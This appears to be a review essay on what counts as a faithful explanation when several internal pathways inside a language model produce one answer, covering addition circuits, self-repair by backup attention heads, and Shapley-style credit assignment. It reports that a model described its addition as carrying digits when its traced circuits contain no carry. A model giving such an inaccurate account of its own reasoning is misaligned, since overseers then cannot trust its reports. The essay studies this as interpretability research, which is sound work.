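# Standards for faithful explanation when several internal pathways produce one answer

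## How one answer can come from several pathways

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Training automatically sets the model's millions or billions of internal numbers, and programmers cannot tell why it gave a particular answer just by reading them. People who want to know why usually ask the model how it got the answer or read its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it wrote along the way. Such an account is a faithful explanation if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, but an unfaithful account can also be convincing.

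The usual reference for this definition is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which criticizes researchers for conflating plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". In the paper's example, a judge consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst thing to give that judge.

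Jacovi and Goldberg also identified the assumptions behind the tests then in use. One of these, the Model Assumption, holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reject it in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, using the counterexample that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list through different steps.

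The sorting example involves two programs with one process each. A language model can run two processes in a single network on the same question, which is harder to fit to the definition because it refers to the reasoning process in the singular. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for faithfulness to be judged by degree instead of as a yes or no. That helps when an explanation is roughly right, but it does not settle which process or processes the explanation should describe when two were running.

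The design of language models such as GPT-2 and Claude makes it common for several pathways to produce one answer. A pathway is a set of internal components that together carry information from the input towards the answer. These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers containing attention heads and blocks of neurons. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons transform the information at each position. Each component adds its output to a shared running total, and the final total determines a score, called the logit, for every possible next token. Many components can therefore raise the same token's score at once.

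### Two pathways in one sum

In the best-known worked example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They trained a stand-in for the network, built from "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept each, and graphed which features drove which others on this prompt.

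One pathway in the graph estimates the sum's rough size. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. A second pathway deals only with the last digit. Features that detect a number ending in 9 feed a kind of lookup table entry, "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither pathway determines the answer alone. The first narrows it to a handful of numbers around 92, the second narrows it to numbers ending in 5, and only 95 fits both.

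An experiment on a different text supports this division of labour. The same lookup feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995, so only the last digit changed.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but neither pathway, as they describe it, contains a carry. They checked whether the conversational wording had changed the arithmetic, and found the same features in the graph for that version. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a separate process of adjustment during training gave it the circuits that do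 the adding, so its explanation did not have to match its method.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this mismatch as a latent shortcut, a type of failure in which the written account is "lossy, not false". That seems generous. The step "6 + 9 = 15" corresponds to the last-digit pathway, which turns a 6 and a 9 into a 5, but the carry and the separate sum of the tens correspond to nothing in the published graph, and the written account omits the rough-size pathway. However, the graph is a simplification, and the model could perform a carry in the part that wasn't traced. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and they stress that even their successes capture a small fraction of what the model does.

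### Either, both, or a bit of each

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from logic gates to describe how pathways can combine. When components A₁ and A₂ both feed a component B, they can form an OR combination, in which either input is enough for B to perform its function (B = A₁ ∨ A₂). In an AND combination, B needs both inputs (B = A₁ ∧ A₂). In an ADDER combination, each input contributes its own share (B = A₁ + A₂).

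Researchers tell these apart by ablation, which means switching off a component, or replacing its activity, to see what changes in the output.

| Combination | Ablate one input | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Little or no change | The effect disappears |
| AND | The effect disappears | No further loss |
| ADDER | The effect shrinks | The effect shrinks further |

Chen and colleagues sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers favour because it is small enough to analyse in detail, into AND, OR and ADDER types. They then removed one or two connections into the same component, thirty times for each type, and the damage followed the pattern in the table. OR combinations almost always joined parts with the same function, so one could replace another, while AND combinations joined parts with different functions. ADDER combinations contributed most to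 the output. How common each type is remains unclear because the counts depended heavily on the search method. One method found the three types in nearly equal numbers, while another found far more ADDER connections than either of the other types.

The sum 36 + 59 is an AND case if the question is whether the model answers 95, but the pathways produce that answer by adding to scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rough pathway adds 2 points to the score of every number from 88 to 96, and the last-digit pathway adds 2 points to every number ending in 5. Then 95 scores 4 and no other number scores more than 2. Ablating the last-digit pathway leaves nine numbers tied at 2, and ablating the rough one leaves 95 tied with 5, 15, 25 and every other number ending in 5. As the pathways are removed one after the other, the score of 95 falls in equal steps from 4 to 2 to 0, which is the ADDER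 pattern. Its lead over the next-highest number drops from 2 to 0 when either pathway is removed, which is the AND pattern. So the label depends partly on what one measures, and that choice also matters a good deal when dividing credit among the pathways.

Another case from Lindsey and colleagues is harder to label. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached Austin by way of Texas, while a shortcut that skips this step ran in parallel. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The shortcut was evidently too weak to keep the answer at Austin when another pathway supported a different one. Whether the two routes form an OR depends on whether the shortcut could have produced Austin without that competition, which this experiment does not show.

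### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

When pathways combine by OR, an explanation that names only one can pick a pathway that was active but that the answer did not need. The classic evidence comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a store and John then hands a drink to somebody. The correct completion is "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

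Three of the model's 144 attention heads, all in the late layers, do most of the copying of the name to the output. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name belongs here while keeping the information that some name does. They found that setting the output to zero instead gave noisy results, and later components may rely on the output having its usual average value.

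Wang and colleagues expected that ablating all three main heads would severely reduce performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had begun moving the name to the output, which they do not normally do. Before the ablation, four of them already resembled the main heads, while the others behaved differently, for instance by attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues called all eight backup heads. The wider phenomenon, in which later components make up for an ablated one, is now called self-repair.

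The same researchers noted that if a model had two identical circuits joined by an OR, a description of either one would be enough to reproduce the model's output, and so would pass the test they call faithfulness. (This circuit faithfulness is narrower than the property defined above. It requires only that a selected part of the network, with the rest ablated, reproduce the whole network's output.) Something similar happened in practice. A circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right name did at least as well on this test as the fuller circuit of 26 heads. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, and the fuller one came within 0.46.

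Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when any set of parts is removed from both. The fuller circuit passed when they chose the parts at random or by type, but when they searched for the worst case, the gap reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56.

### How common self-repair is, and how complete

One kind of sentence in one small model is limited evidence. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text, running several families of models, in most cases on a million tokens. They first measured a head's direct effect, the amount by which its own output raises the logit of the correct next token. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower that logit by about the same amount. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit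 by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

In every model family that Rushing and Nanda tested, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model partly compensated when the head was ablated. The repair was seldom complete, and ablation usually still made the prediction slightly but noticeably worse. For the same head, the amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it overshot and improved the prediction. Part of the effect came from rescaling rather than from a second pathway. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales its running total to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the total, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

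In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the GPT-2 case again in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and confirmed the redundancy. Ablating the three main heads moved the margin between the names by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or about 11%. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, as expected of an OR, where each part looks dispensable as long as another remains. When the researchers ablated the main heads and held the identified backup heads at their normal output, so that these could not respond, the margin fell sharply, which implies that those backups were doing much of the repair. In eight other models from six architecture families, adding heads that gained importance after an ablation completed the circuit better than adding the same number of random heads.

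Researchers disagree about what those heads were doing before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe a dormant branch that becomes active. Another possibility, which Rushing and Nanda had already noticed in some neurons, is that a later component was already active and partly cancelling the ablated one. If one component adds 1 to the right answer's score and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. An observer would record 0.7 of repair, although no dormant component became active.

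In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that self-repair comes largely from counterweights rather than dormant spares. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging statements true or false, a task on which one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. They gradually turned down the signal in those neurons instead of deleting it. A dormant spare should do nothing until the signal falls to some point and then switch on, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the reduction. Of 81 downstream directions (neurons and similar units), 68 reliably responded in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the GPT-2 name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach also responded in proportion, and all seven were counterweights.

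That leaves three heads unexplained, and a true-or-false task gives only limited support for a general claim. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) suggests that the two processes can occur together. As the researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that normally suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so. The researchers also measured repair in OPT and Llama models, but they did not remove the same amount from each model, so the results do not show which family repairs itself most.

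Both sides accept that an answer can survive the loss of the components that mainly produced it. Their dispute matters for explanation because a dormant head played no part in the original answer, while a counterweight was already opposing it.

### Four standards

When a sum has two pathways behind it, or a name has three main heads and eight backups, "the reasoning process" does not refer to a single thing that an explanation could match. There are at least four other ways to define what a faithful explanation should do.

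1. It should match the dominant pathway, the one that contributed most to the answer.
2. It should mention every pathway whose contribution exceeds a set threshold, which is close to the demand of Barez and colleagues that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and how they relate.
3. It should match any one sufficient pathway, meaning a pathway that yields the same answer when all the others are ablated.
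4. It should help an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs, whatever the mechanism, a test that Lyu and colleagues discuss under the name of simulatability.

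## Dividing credit among pathways

Matching an explanation to the dominant pathway requires knowing which pathway contributed most, and mentioning every pathway above a threshold requires a score for each one. Most methods for producing such scores come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the pathways are the players, and the payoff is whatever the researcher chooses to measure in the model's output.

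### The value function

A value function v assigns a number v(S) to each set S of pathways left running while the researcher ablates all the others. With n pathways there are 2ⁿ such sets, from the empty set ∅ to the full set N. The simplest v is 1 if the model keeps its answer and 0 otherwise, but v can also be the answer's logit or the logit difference that Wang and colleagues used. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022), which treats attention heads as the players, uses the model's task score minus its score with every head switched off. The subtraction makes v(∅) zero, which the formulas below assume.

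The value function also depends on what replaces an ablated pathway's output. Wang and colleagues tried two replacements, averages and zeros, which can give the same set of heads different values.

Suppose a model has three pathways, A, B and C, and keeps its answer if A runs, or if B and C both run. A might retrieve a memorised fact, while B and C each do half of a calculation that leads to the same answer. Then v is 1 for {A}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for ∅, {B} and {C}.

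### Four ways to assign credit

The leave-one-out effect of a pathway i is the change in value when a researcher removes it and keeps all the others:

v(N) − v(N without i)

In the example, B and C still produce the answer when A is removed, and A still produces it when either B or C is removed. The effect of removing each pathway alone is therefore 0, even though removing all three would eliminate the answer.

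The backup heads in GPT-2 small pose the same problem. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect of zero in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect twice, before and after removing the main heads. In the example, removing B changes nothing while A runs, but eliminates the whole answer once A is off. When they ranked heads by single-ablation effect to identify the eight backup heads, the ranking scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew between the two measurements scored 0.94.

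The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes every possible context into account. Start with all pathways off and switch them on one at a time in some order, noting how much the value rises as each comes on. A pathway's Shapley value is its average rise over all n! orders. Many orders put the same set S in front of pathway i, so the average can also be a weighted sum over the sets that do not contain i:

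φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Three pathways can be added in six orders. Adding A produces the answer in four of them (ABC, ACB, BAC and CAB), adding C produces it in BCA, and adding B produces it in CBA. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list the four axioms behind this formula. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to v(N). Symmetry requires equal credit for two players that add the same amount to every set, and the dummy axiom requires zero credit for a player that never adds anything. Additivity requires a player's credit under the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of its credits under each. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. Leave-one-out effects fail efficiency in the example because they add up to 0, while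 v(N) is 1. More generally, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages the same rises but gives every set of other pathways equal weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

A secures the answer when it joins ∅, {B} or {C}, but {B, C} already secures it without A, so A's index is 3/4. B secures it only when it joins {C}, and C only when it joins {B}, so each has an index of 1/4. The three indices add up to 5/4, so they are not shares of a whole.

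The Deegan–Packel index starts from the minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets that keep the answer and stop doing so if any member is removed. In the example these are {A} and {B, C}. The set {A, B} also keeps the answer, but it is not minimal because A is enough. Each minimal set receives an equal share of the credit and divides it equally among its members. With M as the collection of minimal sufficient sets, the formula is

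DPᵢ = (1 / |M|) × Σ 1/|S|, over the sets S in M that contain i

A gets the whole of one half, while B and C split the other half and get 1/4 each.

| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Three of the four measures rank A first, but whether B and C receive enough credit to mention depends on which of the three is used. With a threshold of 0.2, an explanation could omit B and C under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf or Deegan–Packel index.

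*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) uses a version of the Deegan–Packel index without the division by |M|, so the credits add up to the number of minimal sets, and proves that this version is the only index that satisfies the paper's four axioms. Dividing by |M| keeps the total at 1, but it makes each pathway's share depend on how many minimal sets there are. If a fourth pathway D could also produce the answer alone, A's share would drop from 1/2 to 1/3, although A's own minimal set had not changed. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) shows that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable, because no index with a constant total can satisfy the other three axioms. This result also assumes a monotone yes-or-no value function, meaning that switching on another pathway never loses the answer. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) finds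 that Deegan–Packel lacks a few other desirable properties of an importance score, though minimal sets are mainly used in this debate to supply counterexamples to Shapley values.

### Where one pathway ends and another begins

Suppose a second researcher treats the calculation as a single pathway and always switches B and C on or off together. There are now two players, either of which is enough on its own, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. The calculation's share has risen from 1/3 to 1/2 and A is no longer the dominant pathway, even though the model hasn't changed.

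This merger doesn't change the total Deegan–Packel share for B and C, because they already had 1/2 between them. Other regroupings can change the shares. If A turned out to be two separate pathways, each sufficient alone, there would be three minimal sets and the calculation's share would fall to 1/3.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, found the same dependence when the players are a model's input features. If a model has two features and gains a third that exactly copies the second, it behaves as before on every realistic input. But the first feature's credit, which was an equally weighted average of what it adds alone and what it adds when the second is known, now weights them 1/3 and 2/3. If the second feature is sensitive, such as race, and the copy is a harmless-looking proxy, two fairness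 audits of the same model can give different figures depending on whether they count the proxy as a feature.

This is a serious problem for explanations of language models because researchers have not agreed on a unit. They have used neurons, attention heads and larger blocks as players, and a pathway can contain any number of them. Researchers who claim that one pathway is dominant need to defend how they drew its boundaries.

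### Substitutes and partners

If two equal pathways have a joint value of 1, symmetry and efficiency require that each get a Shapley value of 1/2, whether they combine as an OR, an AND or an ADDER. But the value of each pathway alone differs: it is 1 in an OR, 0 in an AND and 1/2 in an ADDER.

The pairwise interaction recovers the difference. It is the value of two pathways together minus the sum of their separate values:

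I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j})

| Combination | One pathway alone | Both | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The interaction between two pathways is negative when they can substitute for each other and positive when each depends on the other. Some papers use the opposite sign. Gong and colleagues, for example, define interaction by the damage that ablation does, so two backup pathways have a positive interaction because ablating both does more damage than the two separate ablations combined.

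With three or more pathways, a single interaction number for each pair is not enough, because the interaction can depend on which other pathways are on, and an average hides that difference. In the original example, the interaction between A and B is 0 when C is off, because B contributes nothing without C. When C is on, B can replace A, and the interaction is −1. The interaction between B and C is +1 when A is off and 0 when A is on.

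Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, proved a sharper version of this point for one function, which outputs whether the number of ones among three random bits is odd. Knowing two of the bits does not help predict the output, but knowing all three determines it. One family of interaction indices gives every pair 0, which misses the cooperation among the bits. Another family spreads the three-way effect over the pairs and gives each +1/4 or −1/4. Aghilar and colleagues state that the theorem applies to this kind of function, not to every model.

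Their alternative gives each player three numbers, based on how much the player adds to each possible set of the others. Uniqueness is the smallest amount it adds to any set, redundancy is what it adds alone minus that smallest amount, and synergy is the largest amount it adds to any set minus what it adds alone. In the example with three pathways, A has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0. B and C each have a synergy of 1 and zeros for the other two. These numbers describe the example far better than 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 do, but they no longer divide the credit into shares.

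Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads in the GPT-2 name-copying circuit. Three heads looked negligible or mildly harmful when measured alone but had considerable synergy with others. One of the main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference by 1.2 in its least favourable combination with other heads, so a network's value function need not be monotone. The results for redundancy are harder to interpret. The paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but its averages for the main name-copying heads are 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy. None of the ten was a backup head, and the backup heads may have kept compensating during the measurements.

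### Adding to the score or winning

The choice of value function can change the credit even when the pathways and their boundaries stay fixed. Suppose a strong pathway adds 3 points to the answer's logit, a weak pathway adds 2, and a rival answer scores r with or without them. If the value is the answer's logit, each pathway adds the same amount whichever is added first, so the Shapley values are 3 and 2.

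Now let the value be 1 if the answer beats its rival and 0 if it does not.

| Rival's score r | Pathways that can win alone | Shapley values (strong, weak) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 2 | Either | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Only the strong one | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Between 3 and 5 | Neither | 1/2, 1/2 | +1 |

The two pathways do the same thing in every row. When r is 1, the weak pathway gets half the credit although the model could do without it. When r is 2.5, it gets none, and when r is 4, it again gets half, this time because the model can't produce the answer without it. The strong pathway is always dominant under the logit, but only in the middle band under the yes-or-no value.

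The two value functions measure different things, so neither is the single correct choice. The logit measures how strongly each pathway contributed to the answer's score, while the yes-or-no value measures whether that contribution mattered to the outcome. Someone who asks why the model chose this answer over another presumably cares about the outcome, but a credit that drops from 1/2 to 0 when a competing answer's score rises by a fraction of a point is a poor guide to the mechanism. The logit difference is a partial compromise because it accounts for the competing answer and, as long as the pathways do not affect that answer's score, gives the same stable credits of 3 and 2 as the logit.

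The choice also affects how hard the credit is to calculate. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate contribution from each input feature. When each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, a computer can find the Shapley values of the total score in polynomial time. For the yes-or-no decision based on that score, the same problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of its kind, with no known polynomial-time solution. It becomes manageable if the model's weights have low precision. The difference arises because a term's credit for the score is just its own contribution, while its credit for a win depends on how often it tips the total past the rival, as the table above shows.

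### Objections to Shapley values, and replies

Shapley values owe much of their popularity to their axioms, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms establish less than people think. Additivity is the hardest to justify. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and the dummy axiom). Without additivity, the Shapley value is no longer the only one that satisfies the remaining axioms, and it is not obvious why anyone explaining a model should care about the sum of two games.

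One example is a model that multiplies together independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero until every feature is known, so, as in the AND case, all the features get equal credit, even if one is much larger than the rest.

Another objection is that additive credit can miss the kind of explanation people want. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle's wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton held that the temperature is the better explanation because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Dividing the credit additively among the temperature and the two mutations obscures that difference.

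Two examples support the objection. The beetle's wings follow the rule "A and (B or C)", where A is the temperature, and the three-pathway model follows "A or (B and C)". Both rules give A, B and C Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf and Deegan–Packel indices also each give the same credits under both rules. Yet A is necessary but not sufficient in the beetle, and sufficient but not necessary in the model. Leave-one-out effects do separate the cases, since they are 1, 0 and 0 for the beetle and 0, 0 and 0 for the model. Shapley values alone therefore don't show whether the dominant pathway was necessary or sufficient.

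Kumar and colleagues also object to the artificial inputs that many versions of the method rely on. To see what a feature adds, the method often replaces other features with values that could never occur together, so the credit depends on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. They describe researchers who built discriminatory models that showed no bias on just those inputs, which made the explanations look fair. Ablation inside a network raises the same worry, since later components may receive signals that never occurred in training. Aghilar and colleagues reply that no replacement is uniquely correct, and that choosing one is part of the question being asked. That seems right, but it means researchers should report the replacement along with the credit, and ideally try more than one.

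One proposed repair, by Frye and colleagues, drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This prevents a redundant copy from changing the other credits. But the result depends heavily on the causal knowledge the researcher supplies, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation. In the three-pathway example, A would get all the credit if it were always switched on first and none if it were always switched on last.

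A better reply is that Shapley values of a transformer's logit may be closer to those of a linear model than to those of the multiplying model. The critics themselves show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is what most people would call its influence. A transformer's components also add their outputs to a shared total, but the resemblance is incomplete because later components respond to earlier ones, as the work on self-repair shows.

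Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, offer a different defence, which is that averaging suits one question and people have been using it for another. Their example is a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, the other two add nothing, but the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. As a measure of average contribution this is fine. As a test of which features are redundant it fails, so for that purpose they replace the average with the minimum:

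MinShapᵢ = the smallest value of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all sets S without i

MinShap's main assumption, null monotonicity, is that a feature which adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger one. Under this assumption, the minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out effect is zero. MinShap's advantage over leave-one-out is statistical. In simulations with 20 features, the sets it selected from repeated samples of a mostly linear model had an average overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for leave-one-out. Running leave-one-out on many subsamples matched MinShap on three of the four models tested, but took considerably longer.

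The assumption often fails for pathways. Any AND combination violates it, because B adds nothing to the empty set and everything to {C}. Two pathways that form an AND would each get a MinShap of 0, although the answer needs both. Two that form an OR would also each get 0. Zheng and Raskutti suggest that MinShap could apply to attention heads and circuits, but they warn that null monotonicity may not hold where circuits are strongly redundant, interact nonlinearly or reconfigure under ablation. GPT-2's name-copying heads closely fit that description. The paper's experiments are about selecting statistical features, so whether MinShap works on network components remains an open question.

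### Computing the values inside a network

An exact Shapley value requires computing v for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n players, which is practical only when n is small. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses three players: the query and key, which determine the positions an attention head reads from, and the value, which carries the information it moves. These have only eight subsets. Aghilar and colleagues could still measure all 1,024 subsets of ten heads. A model with 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so at that scale researchers sample random orders of the heads instead.

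Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters (neuron-like units) of Inception-v3, an image classifier, replacing each removed filter's output with its average. They removed filters in sampled orders, stopping each order once the network no longer worked, and spent further samples only on filters that might belong among the top 100. On a smaller network, this selective sampling cut the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000. Removing the 10 highest-ranked filters from Inception-v3 reduced its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. For individual image classes, the Shapley ranking was more effective than leave-one-out at finding critical filters. This is decent evidence that Shapley values identify components that matter, but it does not show that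 the sizes of the credits are right.

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) estimated Shapley values for the 144 attention heads in each of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. They also saved time by cutting orders short, stopping once fewer than half of the heads remained. This rule could undervalue redundant pathways, because a pathway that is sufficient alone adds most when few others are active, and the rule skips those sets.

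Dixit and colleagues studied a much larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, which has 256 "experts", blocks that the model activates selectively for each token. They sampled 1,000 of the 256! possible orders of the experts, which took just under nine days on a single A100 GPU. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 14 percentage points, about as much as removing one of the highest-ranked experts. They suggest that redundancy may explain why removing the 70 did so little damage, but they acknowledge that individual contributions are not enough to detect it, and they leave pairwise analysis of the experts to later work.

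Approximations can reduce the computation further. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates values for all 704 heads of TinyLlama, a small open model, from pairwise terms. A natural way to do this is to add each player's value alone to half of its interaction with every other player, which is exact if no effect involves more than two players at once. Applied to A, B and C, this gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2 instead of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The credits add up to twice the true total because pairwise terms can't capture the fact that A makes B and C together redundant.

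How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly a model's components interact. *ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates interactions among attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answers multiple-choice questions on American history. Interactions account for a markedly larger share of the heads' effect in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Pruning preserved more accuracy when the choice of which heads to keep took interactions into account than when it used a purely additive ranking.

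## Matching the dominant pathway

The most direct way to use a credit score is to count an explanation as faithful if it describes the pathway with the most credit, even if it leaves out all the others. In the model that can either retrieve a memorised fact (A) or do a two-part calculation (B and C), retrieval has the most credit, so the model's explanation would pass if it said that it had remembered the answer. It would fail if it said that it had worked the answer out, even though the calculation was also running and would have been enough to produce the answer.

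### Why leave the rest out?

The argument for this standard starts from how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social-science publications on explanation and concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes as the explanation. One of Miller's examples is a story, a few paragraphs long, about a fatal car accident. Its causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, but people cite only a few.

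A longer list of pathways can also mislead. Miller describes an experiment in which Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made both sets of predictions less extreme. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts were chosen at random, which suggests that listeners normally assume everything they hear matters. An explanation that lists a dozen pathways might dilute the main one in the same way. But a pathway that contributed a little is still relevant, so the experiment supports leaving out irrelevant facts more clearly than leaving out the second-strongest pathway.

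Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They regard a good explanation as a compression that helps someone understand. A full trace of a network's computation on one input always exists and proves that the output follows from the input, but they do not consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the idea to written reasoning and argues that it is unreasonable to expect a compressed account to capture every influential factor.

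These works support short explanations, but none says that describing only the largest cause is enough for faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness by how closely an explanation matches the model's internal activity at each layer, and they think the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more detail than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

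Ambsdorf (2022), *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, comes closer by defining a faithful explanation as one that communicates "the most important aspects" of the model's reasoning process, meaning the inputs or operations that determine the output most strongly. But "aspects" is plural, and Ambsdorf doesn't specify how important an aspect must be. In the thesis's main example, a model sees people on a tennis court, correctly names the sport, and explains that they are holding tennis rackets. Ambsdorf calls the explanation unfaithful because the answer also depended on the people and the net. The dominant-pathway standard would accept it if the rackets had influenced the answer most.

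### People do not choose the largest cause

The research on selection also poses a problem for the standard, because people often select causes by something other than the size of their contribution. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, people prefer "because of faulty seals" to "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere". If the explosion needed both, the two causes form an AND, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Neither dominates, but people still choose easily because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are not. Miller reports that people look for what was abnormal, or for what differs between the event and the alternative they had in mind.

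A defender of the standard can build that contrast into the value function. If the oxygen stays switched on throughout, as in any normal launch, the seals get all the credit. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they replaced the outputs of attention heads with averages instead of zeros. This reply seems good, but it leaves "the dominant pathway" without a definite meaning until someone chooses the contrast.

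People's preference for short explanations can also mislead them. In experiments by Lombrozo, participants chose between one disease that explained all of a patient's symptoms and several diseases that explained them separately. Many chose the single disease even when the combination was more likely, and switched only when the combination was much more likely. This preference can make an explanation seem more plausible without making it more faithful.

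Listeners also don't always prefer less complete explanations. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. Participants liked the accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when given them. Explanations that were both accurate and complete gave people the best understanding of the system but required more effort.

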